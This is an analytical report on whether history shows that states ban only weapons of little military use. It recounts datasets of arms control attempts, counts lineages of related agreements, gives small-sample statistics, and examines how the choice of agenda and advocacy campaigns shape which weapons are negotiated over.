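# Does the arms control record show that only weapons of little military use get banned?

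## What is the claim that only weapons of little military use get banned?

Arms control means limits on the weapons that states develop, build, hold or use. A medieval church council forbade the crossbow, to no effect. Treaties against particular weapons began in earnest in 1868, when governments meeting at St Petersburg renounced small explosive bullets. Since then, large groups of states have banned chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and lasers designed to blind. But limits on bombing cities from the air and on submarine attacks against merchant ships collapsed in the world wars, and the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons.

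Many writers conclude from the arms control record that states give up the weapons they can do without and keep the ones that win wars. If that is a general rule, restraining any technology of great military value looks nearly hopeless, however dangerous it is, and diplomats should spend their effort elsewhere. Some forecasts about military AI rely on this reasoning. But the pattern might have other causes, such as which weapons governments chose to negotiate over, how they drafted the agreements, or how historians rated a weapon once they knew whether it had been banned. In that case, a weapon's usefulness is a much poorer guide to what the next negotiation can achieve.

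### The terms

Restraint here means any agreed or tacit limit on developing, holding, deploying or using a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort restraints by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Controls on spread, such as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, keep the underlying technology from states that lack it. A ban prohibits a weapon altogether. A limitation caps numbers or types, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for battleships. A use rule governs only how armies use a weapon in war, for instance by keeping it away from towns. An attempt is a serious proposal for any of these restraints that states negotiated, whether or not they agreed.

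Success is harder to define. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) calls a ban successful when states have enacted it and used the weapon less in practice. Scharre and Lamberth count any agreement, written or unwritten, that restrains what states build, deploy or use, and they exclude signed texts that changed nothing. This report follows them and counts an agreement as successful if it restrained what states did. Success comes in degrees, because few agreements are never violated, and some hold for a decade or two and then break down when the technology or the politics changes.

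A weapon's military utility is how much it helps a particular state reach its military aims, compared with the substitutes that state has at the time. Destructive power alone is a poor measure of it. As Crootof points out, the ban on lasers that blind permanently left armies free to use "dazzlers", which blind temporarily and do much the same job on the battlefield. Armies therefore lost little military utility by giving up the banned lasers.

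Selection bias is error that arises when the cases observed were not picked independently of the thing under study. For example, most flimsy old chairs were thrown out long ago, so a person who judges old furniture by what is in antique shops will conclude that carpenters used to build better. A list of arms control treaties can mislead in a similar way if governments mostly opened talks about weapons of a certain kind.

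### Royse and the "inverse proportion"

An early statement of the claim, which Crootof still quotes at length, appears in Royse's *Aerial Bombardment and the International Regulation of Warfare* (1928). Royse thought international rules could not protect civilians from bombers. He reasoned that countries have no higher authority to limit their competing interests, as the law does within a country, so a conference on the rules of war can do little more than write down what armies are already willing to accept.

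He tested this against the conferences of the previous seventy years, from Paris in 1856 to Washington in 1921–22, and found that they succeeded when a rule fit military utility and failed when it conflicted with a state's vital interest. His main evidence is the two Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907. The delegates left high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes lawful. They condemned expanding bullets, which he considered inefficient, and dropping bombs from free balloons, which he considered perfectly useless. He concluded that a weapon "will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

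He used privateering as an example of a practice that states valued very differently. Privateers were private ships that a government licensed to raid enemy merchant vessels. In Paris in 1856, Britain and France, which had large navies, denounced the practice as barbarous. The United States had a small navy and saw privateers as a reserve fleet, so it refused to sign unless all private property at sea became immune from capture.

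Royse also traced the history of the explosive bullet after 1868, when governments renounced it before any army had used it in war. He reports that the ban earned praise as something close to an international statute. The First World War then showed that such bullets worked well in combat between aircraft, and in 1923 a commission of jurists at The Hague drafted rules that allowed them for that use. Royse saw the principle at work here, with the ban giving way once the weapon proved useful. The example is weaker than he suggested, because governments never adopted the 1923 rules.

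His confidence varied. In the foreword he writes that no effective weapon in modern history had been "voluntarily curbed to the disadvantage of the Power possessing the weapon". Later, just before the sentence about inverse proportion, he warns that the Hague conferences prove no "absolute formula" and no constant principle. The foreword's claim covers only limits that put the weapon's owner at a disadvantage. If two equal rivals both gave up a useful weapon, neither would lose relative to the other, so the case would not contradict him. Many of the bans that people now cite as successes came after he wrote, including those on biological weapons, landmines and blinding lasers.

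### The modern lists of factors

Recent writers have turned Royse's single principle into one factor among several. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, went through weapons from poison to the atomic bomb and picked out six traits that seem to govern how readily states accept rules on them:

- Effectiveness. Watts separates access, meaning the power to reach enemy forces that were out of reach before, from dominance, the power to win battles or whole wars. Both make a weapon resist regulation.
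- Novelty. The record is mixed. States accepted early rules on gas and on bombing from balloons, but resisted early rules on submarines and nuclear weapons.
- Deployment. Once armies have bought a weapon in quantity and trained with it, a ban becomes hard, though limits on use remain possible.
- Medical compatibility. Weapons whose wounds a field hospital can treat in the ordinary way tend to escape regulation. Fragments that do not show up on an X-ray did not escape it.
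- Disruptiveness. Powerful states often try to outlaw weapons that threaten their position, and they rarely manage it.
- Notoriety. Public disgust, whether spontaneous or the work of a campaign, makes regulation easier.

Watts suggests that a weapon's effectiveness may matter most to whether it gets banned, and says that states have "rarely" given up a truly effective weapon for the sake of humanity. Incendiary weapons are a good example. They reach dug-in troops as few other weapons can, which made them harder to outlaw. Governments did agree to restrict their use near concentrations of civilians, but left armies free to use them on soldiers. Counting only bans therefore misses some of the limits placed on useful weapons. Watts also concedes that politics, culture, religion and even the personalities of the people involved may outweigh anything about the weapon itself.

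Crootof, who looked only at bans, lists eight conditions that she says improve a ban's chances of success: the weapon causes needless suffering; nobody can aim it or control its effects; it is ineffective; other means can do the same job; the ban's text is clear and narrow; earlier rules cover the same or a similar weapon; the public and campaign groups care about the issue; and enough states commit themselves, especially those that make and use the weapon. She gives needless suffering little weight on its own, since advocates of nearly every ban have claimed it.

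Two of the eight traits on Crootof's list, effectiveness and the lack of a substitute, concern usefulness, and this report's definition of utility combines them. Most failed bans in her survey aimed at weapons that were both extremely effective and, at the time, unique. Yet she calls the idea that effective weapons can never be banned "not entirely accurate". Her counterexamples are chemical weapons and, more tentatively, landmines. The United States long argued that mines had military value, but in 2014 it pledged to stop producing or acquiring the kind that the treaty forbids. Crootof does not weigh the eight traits against one another, and she could hardly have done so with only nine classes of weapon and warfare as cases. In a later post on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, she merged her list with Watts's and put the weapon's ineffectiveness at the top.

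Scharre and Lamberth, whose appendix tabulates historical attempts at arms control, reorganise these factors around whether states want restraint and whether they can make it work. Whether states want it depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians, the danger of setting off a crisis or an arms race, and disruption of the social or political order. Whether restraint can work depends on how clear the limit is, whether armies can keep to it in practice, whether states can check each other's compliance, and how many states have to take part.

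In this scheme, military value is the most important influence on what states want, and Scharre and Lamberth agree that most successful bans concern weapons that are not particularly effective. But they call it "oversimplified" to conclude that no weapon with military value can be banned. Their main counterexample is gas. The threat alone forces enemy soldiers to wear masks and protective suits, which slow them down and make it harder for them to see and shoot. Any army would like to hamper its opponents this way, yet most have refrained from using gas. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the suffering gas causes and the fear that the enemy would reply in kind.

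Proponents of the claim compare gas with nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but which their owners will not give up. The comparison shows that horror alone cannot explain which weapons states ban. But because gas and nuclear weapons also differ in many other ways, it cannot show that military value made the difference.

### Three versions of the law

The utility law, in its general form, is the claim that the more useful a weapon is, the less likely states are to ban it and keep the ban. People who invoke it may mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

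The strict version holds that states never ban a highly useful weapon. A single clear exception would refute it. The exception would have to be a weapon that a state's planners rated highly before the talks, for which the state had no good substitute, and which it then gave up for good. But people can disagree about whether a weapon meets that test. Crootof says that chemical weapons have proved useful in many situations, while Watts puts them among the weapons that never offered enough advantage to count as effective. A defender of the strict version could rate every banned weapon as less useful after the fact, but then no evidence could refute the claim. Royse's foreword comes close to the strict version, and the three later studies stop short of it.

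The statistical version holds only that bans become rarer as military utility rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states have banned 2 of 20 highly useful weapons (10%) and 8 of 20 weapons of slight use (40%). The two bans on highly useful weapons would refute the strict version but not the statistical one. Evidence against the statistical version would have to show that the ban rate for highly useful weapons was at least as high as the rate for weapons of slight use, in a list compiled without regard to which weapons had been banned. Royse's claim, qualified by "more or less", is a statistical one.

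The causal version is that making a weapon more useful, with all else equal, lowers its chance of being banned. The invented figures cannot establish that. Perhaps most of the 20 useful weapons were also easy to hide, and fewer of them were banned because no state could trust a ban on weapons that others could hide. The causal version would be weakened if, among weapons equally easy to check on, useful ones were banned as often as useless ones. It would also be weakened if a weapon became much more useful and the ban on it held as firmly as before.

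The statistical version of the claim may be enough for a forecaster, as long as the new technology resembles the old weapons in the other factors that drove the outcomes. But a government that wants to know whether better inspection could keep a treaty from failing needs to know what causes failure.

A weapon's military usefulness could work against a ban in two ways. It might stop governments from ever opening talks, or it might cause the talks and treaties they do begin to fail. The total effect of usefulness is its effect on whether a ban ever comes about, while the conditional effect is its effect on whether an attempt succeeds once it is under way. Histories of negotiations mainly provide evidence about the conditional effect, because a weapon that nobody proposed to restrain leaves no negotiation to study.

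### Why usefulness might cause failure

The argument for the causal version is that a state gives up more when it renounces a useful weapon, and gains more by cheating on the deal. No authority above states can punish cheating, so, as Scharre and Lamberth stress, states comply mostly because they fear that others will respond in kind.

A small model makes the cheating half of the argument exact. Two rivals consider giving up a weapon. If both keep it, their advantages cancel and each bears a cost *h* in money, danger and suffering. If both give it up, each bears no cost. A state that secretly keeps the weapon while the other disarms gains an advantage *a*. With probability *p* the other side finds out and rearms, and both are back to bearing *h*. Cheating is then worth (1 − *p*)*a* − *ph* on average, and honesty is worth zero, so the agreement holds only if

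*a* ≤ *h* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

At a 50% chance of detection, the agreement holds only if the advantage from cheating is no greater than the harm from both sides having the weapon. At a 90% chance, the advantage can be up to nine times that harm. If the advantage grows while the harm and the chance of detection stay the same, the agreement eventually breaks down.

The argument depends heavily on *h* and *p* staying fixed as *a* changes. But *h* may rise with *a*, because a weapon that would give one side a great advantage often does great harm when both sides have it. And *p* depends on verifiability, meaning how well a state can check that others comply without exposing its own military secrets, which can be high or low whether or not a weapon is useful.

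The model also assumes that the two rivals are equals, which they seldom are. When one is stronger, a weapon's usefulness to the weaker side can lead the stronger one to want it banned. In his introduction to Royse's book, J. O. Fisher, a captain in the US Navy, recalls that the British government hired the inventor Robert Fulton in 1804 to develop underwater attack. Earl St Vincent thought the prime minister a fool for it, because Britain commanded the seas and a weapon that worked could only take that command away. A century later, after German submarines had come close to doing so, Britain wanted the submarine outlawed but did not succeed. Watts counts the submarine among the disruptive weapons that states repeatedly tried and failed to ban.

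## How many cases are there, and how much can they prove?

Scharre and Lamberth's appendix of past attempts at arms control runs from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which makes it an obvious place to look for evidence of the utility law. Submarines account for two of its six outright failures. States tried to abolish them in 1899 and again in 1921–22, and in 1907, 1930 and 1936 they agreed on rules for submarine warfare, which broke down in war. A fair test of the law would need a list of attempts and their outcomes, a rating of how useful each weapon was at the time, and enough attempts that chance could not easily produce the pattern.

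### A recount of the historical attempts

The table in the appendix has 44 rows. Each gives the weapon, the date and name of the agreement, whether it was legally binding, what kind of restraint it imposed, whether it worked, and why states wanted it. Scharre and Lamberth describe each outcome in a short phrase and give no score, so anyone who wants a count has to sort the phrases into groups. Sorting them gives this:

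| Outcome | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Poisoned bullets (1675), weapons in Antarctica (1959), blinding lasers (1995) |
| Largely or generally successful | 8 | Gas and germ weapons (1925), anti-personnel mines (1997) |
| Mixed, partial or superseded | 5 | Explosive bullets (1868), incendiary weapons (1980) |
| Collapsed later | 3 | Missile defences (1972), intermediate-range missiles (1987), conventional forces in Europe (1990) |
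| Short-lived | 3 | Firearms under Henry VIII (1523), bombs from balloons (1899), size of navies (1922) |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbow (1097), gas shells (1899), bombing of undefended cities (1907), submarines (two rows), land mines (1980) |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows, concealed weapons and fire-tipped weapons in ancient India |
| Total | 44 | |

The first three groups hold 29 of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, so 71% succeeded at least in part. That figure depends on what counts as success. It falls to 39% if only the 16 attempts in the first group count, and rises to 85%, or 35 of 41, if agreements that worked for a while and then lapsed are added to the first three groups. There is a case for including the lapsed agreements, since the treaty on missile defences restrained both superpowers for decades before it collapsed.

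The ratings are also coarse. Scharre and Lamberth rate both the land mine treaty and the cluster munitions treaty "generally successful, with some exceptions", though they describe the cluster munitions treaty as the less successful of the two in their text. By 2022 it had 123 members, compared with 164 for the mine treaty, and Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia had all continued to use cluster munitions.

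Six of the 41 rows record something other than a proposal that states negotiated. One is a church council's condemnation of the crossbow, and two are restrictions that the Tokugawa shogunate in Japan and Henry VIII in England placed on their own subjects' firearms. In the other three, which concern saw-backed bayonets, anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, rivals held back without any explicit agreement. Without these six rows, there are 25 successes in 35 attempts, which is still 71%. But the anti-satellite row shows how much a result can depend on what the coder chooses to count. American and Soviet diplomats began negotiating over these weapons in 1978 but never reached a deal. Scharre and Lamberth record the tacit restraint and rate it a success, while someone coding the negotiations would have to record a failure.

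The bigger problem for testing the utility law is that the table has no column for military value. The closest column, on motives, records why states wanted restraint (for instance, to spare soldiers needless suffering or to avoid an arms race) but not what they would lose by it. Before anyone can use the table to test the law, someone has to rate each weapon's military value, and that person will already know how each attempt at restraint ended, which could bias the ratings.

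Anyone adding the column would also have to decide which agreements the law covers. Five rows deal specifically with nuclear weapons: limits on their testing, spread, numbers, placement on the seabed, and presence in certain regions. Scharre and Lamberth rate all five as successful or generally successful. They also call nuclear weapons "uniquely effective", so the five agreements seem to be counterexamples to the law. A defender would answer that the law is about bans, and that none of the five required a nuclear power to give up its arsenal.

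That answer is fair, but it leaves very few cases to learn from. Going by the table's descriptions, only nine of the 44 rows describe measures meant to stop anyone from making or holding a weapon. They cover firearms in Japan, saw-backed bayonets, submarines, nuclear weapons in the regional zones, biological weapons, intermediate-range missiles, chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Seven of these were at least generally successful, the missile treaty collapsed after the Cold War, and only the submarine ban failed outright. It is hard to learn what makes bans fail from one failure. Counting bans on use as well adds 13 rows with known outcomes, three of them failures, but some of those bans covered only one way of using a weapon, such as bombing undefended cities.

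### Why seven in ten is not the chance of a ban

Scharre and Lamberth write that arms control among states is "the exception rather than the rule", even though seven in ten of the attempts in the table worked. Both can be true because the table lists only attempts, while the remark covers all the military technologies in which states compete, most of which nobody has tried to limit. If states had fielded 200 notable kinds of weapon over the period, a number invented for illustration, the 29 successes would be about 15% of them.

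A forecaster who wants to know whether states will ever restrain a given weapon needs something like the lower figure, because the higher one applies only after an attempt has begun. Weapons that never enter the table may also differ from those that do, so usefulness could have a large effect on whether a weapon is ever banned but a small effect among the weapons in the table, or the reverse.

### The same weapon on both sides

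Some bans on gas have failed and others have succeeded. The 1899 ban on gas shells did not stop armies from using gas in the First World War, but the 1925 Geneva Protocol largely kept it off the battlefields of the Second, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has generally held. Agreements on land mines have also had mixed results. Scharre and Lamberth rate the 1980 rules on their use as unsuccessful and the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines as generally successful. Firearms restrictions lasted about 250 years in Japan and 20 in Henry VIII's England.

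A weapon's military utility can explain why one attempt to restrain it failed and another worked only if that utility changed between the two attempts. For mines, it may have. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War many governments may have felt they were giving up mines they were not using anyway. On that view, mines had become less useful to them between 1980 and 1997, and the record on mines is consistent with the claim that only weapons of little military use get banned.

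But other things also changed, including the wording of the agreements and the strength of the public campaigns behind them. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to rate each weapon's military value separately for each attempt, using what planners said about it at the time. A single rating for "gas" or "mines" would hide the change that the law's defenders rely on. It would be especially risky for gas, because experts still dispute its value.

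### What other datasets count

Other researchers have compiled lists with different rules for inclusion. The political scientist Sarah Kreps's dataset, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, lists all the agreements proposed since 1945, with any dates of signature and entry into force. Including proposals is useful because a list of signed treaties leaves out failed talks. But the dates show only whether governments agreed on a text, not whether it restrained anyone, and the dataset's description mentions no measure of military utility. The focus on formal commitments reflects the subject of a 2018 article with the same title, which is about cooperation on nuclear security and how far states want to bind themselves when they fear that others will cheat.

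A doctoral thesis from Leiden comes closer to measuring success. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, studied agreements since 1918 that limit the number or location of non-nuclear forces. His cases include the peace treaties imposed on the losers of both world wars, the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, demilitarised islands, and ceasefires that created buffer zones. His main table has 38 rows:

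- 18 successes
- 10 failures
- 4 moderate results
- 5 agreements overtaken by events
- 1 treaty that never entered into force

Leaving out the last one, 18 of 37 (49%) succeeded. The agreements overtaken by events include several of the 1947 peace treaties. Lippert stresses that many agreements ended because political relations improved, and he does not count those as collapses.

His rate is well below the 71% in Scharre and Lamberth's table, partly because he counts and grades the same agreements differently. Scharre and Lamberth treat the naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 as one case and call the result short-lived. Lippert treats them as three cases, a moderate result followed by two failures.

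Both lists also include few talks that never produced an agreement. Lippert describes the negotiations between NATO and the Warsaw Pact over mutual force reductions in central Europe, which lasted fifteen years without result, and the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34, held while governments were discussing bans on weapons such as long-range bombers. Neither appears in his table or in Scharre and Lamberth's. Of the six failures in Scharre and Lamberth's table, five are rules that somebody adopted and others ignored, and the sixth is a proposed submarine ban that fell through before it took effect. Adding the two missing negotiations as failures would lower the success rate only from 71% to 67%, but nobody knows how many more such talks there were.

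Lippert does not rate military utility either. To explain why agreements succeed, he uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small sets of cases that looks for combinations of conditions that go together with an outcome. His conditions are:

- how much the parties delegate to an independent body
- whether limits apply to a state's whole territory or inventory
- whether they demilitarise a particular area
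- whether great powers are rivals

In a separate chapter, he asks whether the stronger side thought the balance of forces was dangerously unstable and whether states could afford to go on competing. These questions concern how badly a government wants an agreement, not how useful a particular weapon is to it. Many of his cases involve no particular weapon. For the Åland Islands in the Baltic, which Finland may not fortify, a researcher would have to rate the usefulness of a garrison instead.

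*Brakeman or booster?* narrows the unit further, to 24 US decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021. It uses the simplest form of the same method, in which each condition is either present or absent. It finds that the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate, together with other factors, contributed to the decline of American arms control policy after the Cold War. An election can change the Senate without changing how useful a weapon is, so rating weapons by their usefulness would miss this cause of failure. But all 24 decisions are American, so they cannot show how much politics mattered in Moscow or Beijing.

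The available lists differ in what they count and in their criteria for success, and none includes ratings of military utility. Anyone who cites "the record" to support the utility law is therefore relying on an informal rating of the weapons, usually their own.

### Agreements that descend from one another

Even a table with a good utility column would contain less evidence than its number of rows suggests, because many of the agreements belong to a lineage, a chain of agreements on the same or a similar weapon in which each builds on the last. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control often works this way. They trace the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons to ancient taboos against poison, and the 1899 ban on expanding bullets to the 1868 ban on explosive ones. They also think the success of the land mine treaty probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible.

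The poison lineage alone accounts for seven of the 41 rows with known outcomes:

- poisoned bullets in 1675
- gas shells in 1899
- poison in general in 1899 and 1907
- gas and germ weapons in 1925
- biological weapons in 1972
- the export controls of the Australia Group, an informal club of supplier states, in 1985
- chemical weapons in 1993

Six of the seven were at least generally successful, but they all reflect one old taboo, so they provide less evidence than six independent cases would. If gas has little military use, they support the claim that states give up only such weapons, and if gas is useful, they count against it. Either way, they should not be counted as six separate pieces of evidence.

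Scharre and Lamberth's table does not group related agreements consistently. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has two rows, one for weapons of mass destruction in orbit and one for weapons on the moon. Four regional treaties appear in both the row on nuclear tests and the row on nuclear-free zones. But five successive agreements on American and Soviet or Russian nuclear arsenals, from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2011, share a single row. These inconsistencies matter little in a summary of history but a good deal in a statistical test that assumes the rows are independent.

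Lippert deals with the problem in one of his analyses by merging the peace treaties that followed each world war into one case per war, because the Allied leaders took a similar approach to all the defeated states. That cuts his list from 38 rows to 29. The treaties with Germany, Hungary and Bulgaria after the First World War, which count as three failures in the longer list, become part of one case.

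Deciding which agreements to merge takes judgement. Lippert keeps the demilitarisation of the Dodecanese islands separate, although it is part of the 1947 peace treaty with Italy, because of its importance to relations between Greece and Turkey. He also splits the peace treaties up again when he counts how many agreements states signed in each historical period. That is reasonable, since each treaty was signed separately even if the Allies designed them together.

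A researcher who groups agreements into lineages must also decide how to score a lineage with mixed results. The mines and cluster munitions lineage failed in 1980 and succeeded in 1997 and 2008. It counts as a success if scored by its latest attempt or by the majority of its attempts, but as a failure if scored by its first. Because there are so few lineages, the choice of scoring rule can determine the overall result.

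### What a perfect split would prove

A hypothetical example shows how much lineages matter. Suppose a researcher has rated every weapon fairly and finds 14 attempted bans. All eight attempts to ban low-utility weapons succeeded, and all six attempts to ban high-utility weapons failed. This pattern fits the law perfectly.

How likely is it that chance alone would produce it? The standard way to answer with small numbers is Fisher's exact test. Take it as given that eight of the 14 attempts succeeded, and suppose that utility had nothing to do with which ones. Then every set of eight attempts was equally likely to be the successful set. The number of such sets is

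14! / (8! × 6!) = 3,003.

Only one of the possible groups of eight consists of exactly the eight low-utility attempts, so the probability of getting the perfect split by chance is 1 in 3,003, which is too small to put down to luck.

Now suppose the 14 attempts belong to just six lineages, three of low utility and three of high utility, and that within each lineage the later attempts repeated the outcome of the first. That leaves six independent cases, three of which succeeded. There are 20 ways to pick three cases out of six, so the chance of a perfect split by luck rises to 1 in 20, even though the historical record is the same.

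The evidence also becomes fragile. Suppose a second historian reclassifies one of the high-utility lineages as a success. Four of the six lineages have then succeeded, including all three of low utility. There are 15 ways to pick four lineages out of six, and the three that include every low-utility lineage favour the law most, so a split at least that favourable has a chance of 3 in 15, or 1 in 5. With 14 independent attempts, the evidence would have stayed strong after the same kind of correction, because recoding one high-utility attempt as a success would have raised the chance from 1 in 3,003 to about 1 in 334.

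Disagreements of this size are common in the real record, as in the cases of the naval treaties and the anti-satellite talks. If recoding a single case could overturn a conclusion, then that conclusion is not worth much.

These figures give the chance of such a split if usefulness made no difference. The chance that usefulness makes no difference, given such a split, also depends on how plausible the law was beforehand. Since there are good theoretical reasons to expect states to keep useful weapons, a reader may reasonably believe the law on weaker evidence than a split with a 1 in 3,003 chance. But that belief would rest mostly on the theory and only a little on the historical cases. Even the strongest split would be evidence only about the statistical version of the law, not the causal one.

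### How high could the true success rate be?

An unbroken run of failures among highly useful weapons can seem to support the strict version of the law. But a run of failures is also what one would often see if success were merely uncommon. If the true chance of success is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often take as an upper bound the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

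*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If six independent attempts to ban weapons of high military utility all failed, the upper bound on the success rate for such attempts is 39%. At that rate, six in a row would still fail about one time in 20. With three failures the bound is 63%, so the record could not rule out that such attempts succeed more often than not.

Real lineages probably fall somewhere between these two cases. The 2008 cluster munitions treaty owed a lot to the land mine treaty, but governments could still have rejected it. A formula from survey statistics covers the range in between. If each lineage contains *m* attempts, and the outcomes of two attempts in the same lineage have a correlation of ρ, then *n* attempts carry about as much information as

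*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For six attempts in three pairs, a correlation of 0 leaves six independent cases and a correlation of 1 leaves three. A correlation of 0.5 leaves four, for which the upper bound is about 53%.

A forecaster who wants a rough best guess rather than an upper bound can use Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that, before any attempts, every success rate is equally likely, and it estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). The table shows both figures.

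| Independent attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the true success rate | Laplace's estimate for the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 4 | 53% | 17% |
| 6 | 39% | 13% |
| 29 | 10% | 3% |

Laplace's starting assumption is crude, and someone convinced by the theory behind the utility law would start and end with a lower estimate of the chance of success. But three or six failures would not reduce that estimate to zero unless the forecaster had ruled out success before looking at any cases.

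The strict version would need 29 failures in a row, all independent and all involving highly useful weapons, to bring the upper bound just below 10% (last row). Scharre and Lamberth's table, which starts in antiquity, contains six outright failures of any kind. Two of them concern the submarine, so the six belong to at most five lineages.

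## How does the choice of what to negotiate over affect the pattern?

Nearly every weapon in the table by Scharre and Lamberth is there because somebody once thought a limit on it worth proposing, and the dataset by Kreps also begins with proposals. Neither list can show why states never negotiate over most weapons. (The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who ask why arms control is rare, point to the military secrets that inspections would expose.)

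A weapon ends up banned only if somebody gets states to negotiate and the negotiation then works:

chance of a ban = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Military utility can affect both whether states negotiate over a weapon and whether those negotiations succeed. Its total effect on bans includes both stages, while its conditional effect includes only the success of negotiations. A list of bans mixes the two stages, so isolating the chance of success requires a list of attempts. Even that list gives a fair picture only if the weapons that states negotiated over resemble the ones they left alone.

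### Who puts a weapon on the agenda

Governments seldom want to devote a conference to a proposal they expect to fail. Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* describes how American officials prepared for the talks that produced the Washington Naval Treaty. One navy captain, F. H. Schofield, drafted a proposal to abolish submarines everywhere, arguing that this would hardly change the relative strength of the world's navies. Otherwise the planners barely considered abolishing any type of weapon, because they saw "little promise of success" in it. The president, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes and Assistant Secretary of the Navy Theodore Roosevelt Jr. agreed that they could hope only to reduce or limit arms. The delegation therefore proposed limits on tonnage. A list of attempted bans leaves out those that these officials dismissed before the conference opened.

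Powerful governments can also keep other countries' proposals off the agenda. Erickson, in *Changing History?*, points out that the states with the strongest armed forces tend to have the most formal say over what international institutions discuss. In the 1970s Sweden and other small states wanted to prohibit anti-personnel mines, but the superpowers opposed this, and the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions contained no restrictions on particular weapons. Two decades later Canada avoided the same obstacle by inviting governments that favoured a ban to negotiate outside the United Nations, without requiring consensus, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in December 1997.

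Erickson thinks the large states that disliked the mine treaty made little effort to block it, partly because mines had low strategic value overall. If she is right, a campaign against a more useful weapon would have met much stronger resistance before any talks began. Such resistance is one way a weapon's usefulness could reduce the number of attempts to negotiate a ban.

Yet the same great powers negotiated at length over their most powerful weapons. Erickson writes that the superpowers set a Cold War agenda centred on the risk of nuclear war, but the agreements they reached let them keep their weapons. Whoever sets the agenda chooses the kind of restraint as well as the weapon. If governments propose caps for the weapons they value and bans for the ones they don't, most bans will cover weapons of little use, but that pattern would not show how a proposed ban on a valuable weapon would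 fare.

States that fear a weapon more than they need it have the opposite incentive. They may propose banning a very useful weapon even when they expect other states to refuse, which adds failures to the record.

### Why campaigners take up some weapons and ignore others

Since the early 1990s, campaign groups have done much of the choosing. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2011) notes that campaigns had led to bans on several weapons, while campaigners had ignored at least as many equivalent ones. To find out why, she compared two weapons that states had already banned, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that had received no serious consideration, depleted uranium and autonomous weapons. Depleted uranium is a dense by-product of uranium enrichment that armies use in shells to pierce tank armour. Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets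 without a human decision.

She concluded that much depends on decisions inside the best-connected organisations in the network, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. A small group can gather allies to campaign against a weapon, but the issue is unlikely to reach the global agenda unless one of these organisations adopts it.

Carpenter gave more detail on depleted uranium in a later post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. A coalition had lobbied for a ban since 2003, but neither the Red Cross committee nor Human Rights Watch had made it a priority. When Carpenter mapped which organisations belonged to which campaigns in 2012, she found that the coalition's members had more ties to the nuclear and environmental movements than to the organisations that had worked on mines and cluster munitions. The issue also fell between health, environment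 and arms control, and her research found that such issues have the hardest time gaining a foothold. Leading organisations prefer campaigns that let them combine victims' testimony with statistics and trace the harm to a clear cause. For depleted uranium, there was plenty of testimony but few large studies of exposed populations.

None of these reasons concerns military usefulness. If campaigners choose which weapons to oppose for such reasons, some weapons remain unbanned because no well-connected group asked for a ban, and the lack of one is weak evidence of how useful they are.

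A chemist who commented on the post offered a simpler explanation, that depleted uranium is much less dangerous than its critics claim. If so, it was never equivalent to the landmine, and its neglect is unsurprising. The coalition's coordinator replied that UN agencies regard contaminated sites as a health risk, and that nobody had properly measured civilian exposure.

Carpenter's four cases are also hard to use against the utility law, because military usefulness could explain their outcomes about as well as network ties do. The two banned weapons arguably had less military value than the two neglected ones, since depleted uranium shells are good at destroying tanks and several armies expect a great deal from autonomous weapons.

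Autonomous weapons make a better test, because campaigners changed their minds about them. In 2011 Carpenter still listed them as neglected. In the spring of 2013 a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, she notes that other organisations had long avoided the issue but joined readily once Human Rights Watch took the lead. It is hard to believe that armies came to expect less from autonomous weapons in those two years, so a drop in utility cannot explain why the campaign began, while Carpenter's account can.

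The outcome fits the utility law better. Campaigners can put a valuable weapon on the agenda without being able to get the states that want it to agree to a ban. *Handle with Care*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Carr Center, reports that nine years after the launch there was still no ban, and that a review conference had failed to agree on whether new law was needed.

### How selection can create the pattern

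As an invented example, suppose there are 100 weapons of low military use and 100 of high military use. Governments try to ban 40 of the first group and only 4 of the second, and half the attempts in each group succeed.

| | Low utility | High utility |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts | 40 | 4 |
| Bans | 20 | 2 |
| Bans per attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Bans per weapon | 20% | 2% |

Of the 22 bans, 20 (91%) are on weapons of low utility. This is because governments negotiate over highly useful weapons less often. When they do, the talks produce a ban about half the time, the same rate as for other weapons. Someone who saw only the list of bans might wrongly conclude that talks over useful weapons nearly always fail.

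A defender of the utility law could reasonably reply that governments may have made only four attempts to ban useful weapons because those weapons were useful. If so, usefulness does reduce the chance that a weapon is ever banned, from 20% to 2%. It has no effect on whether an attempted ban succeeds, and the historian is wrong only on that point. A forecaster who knows only that a weapon is useful should start from 2%.

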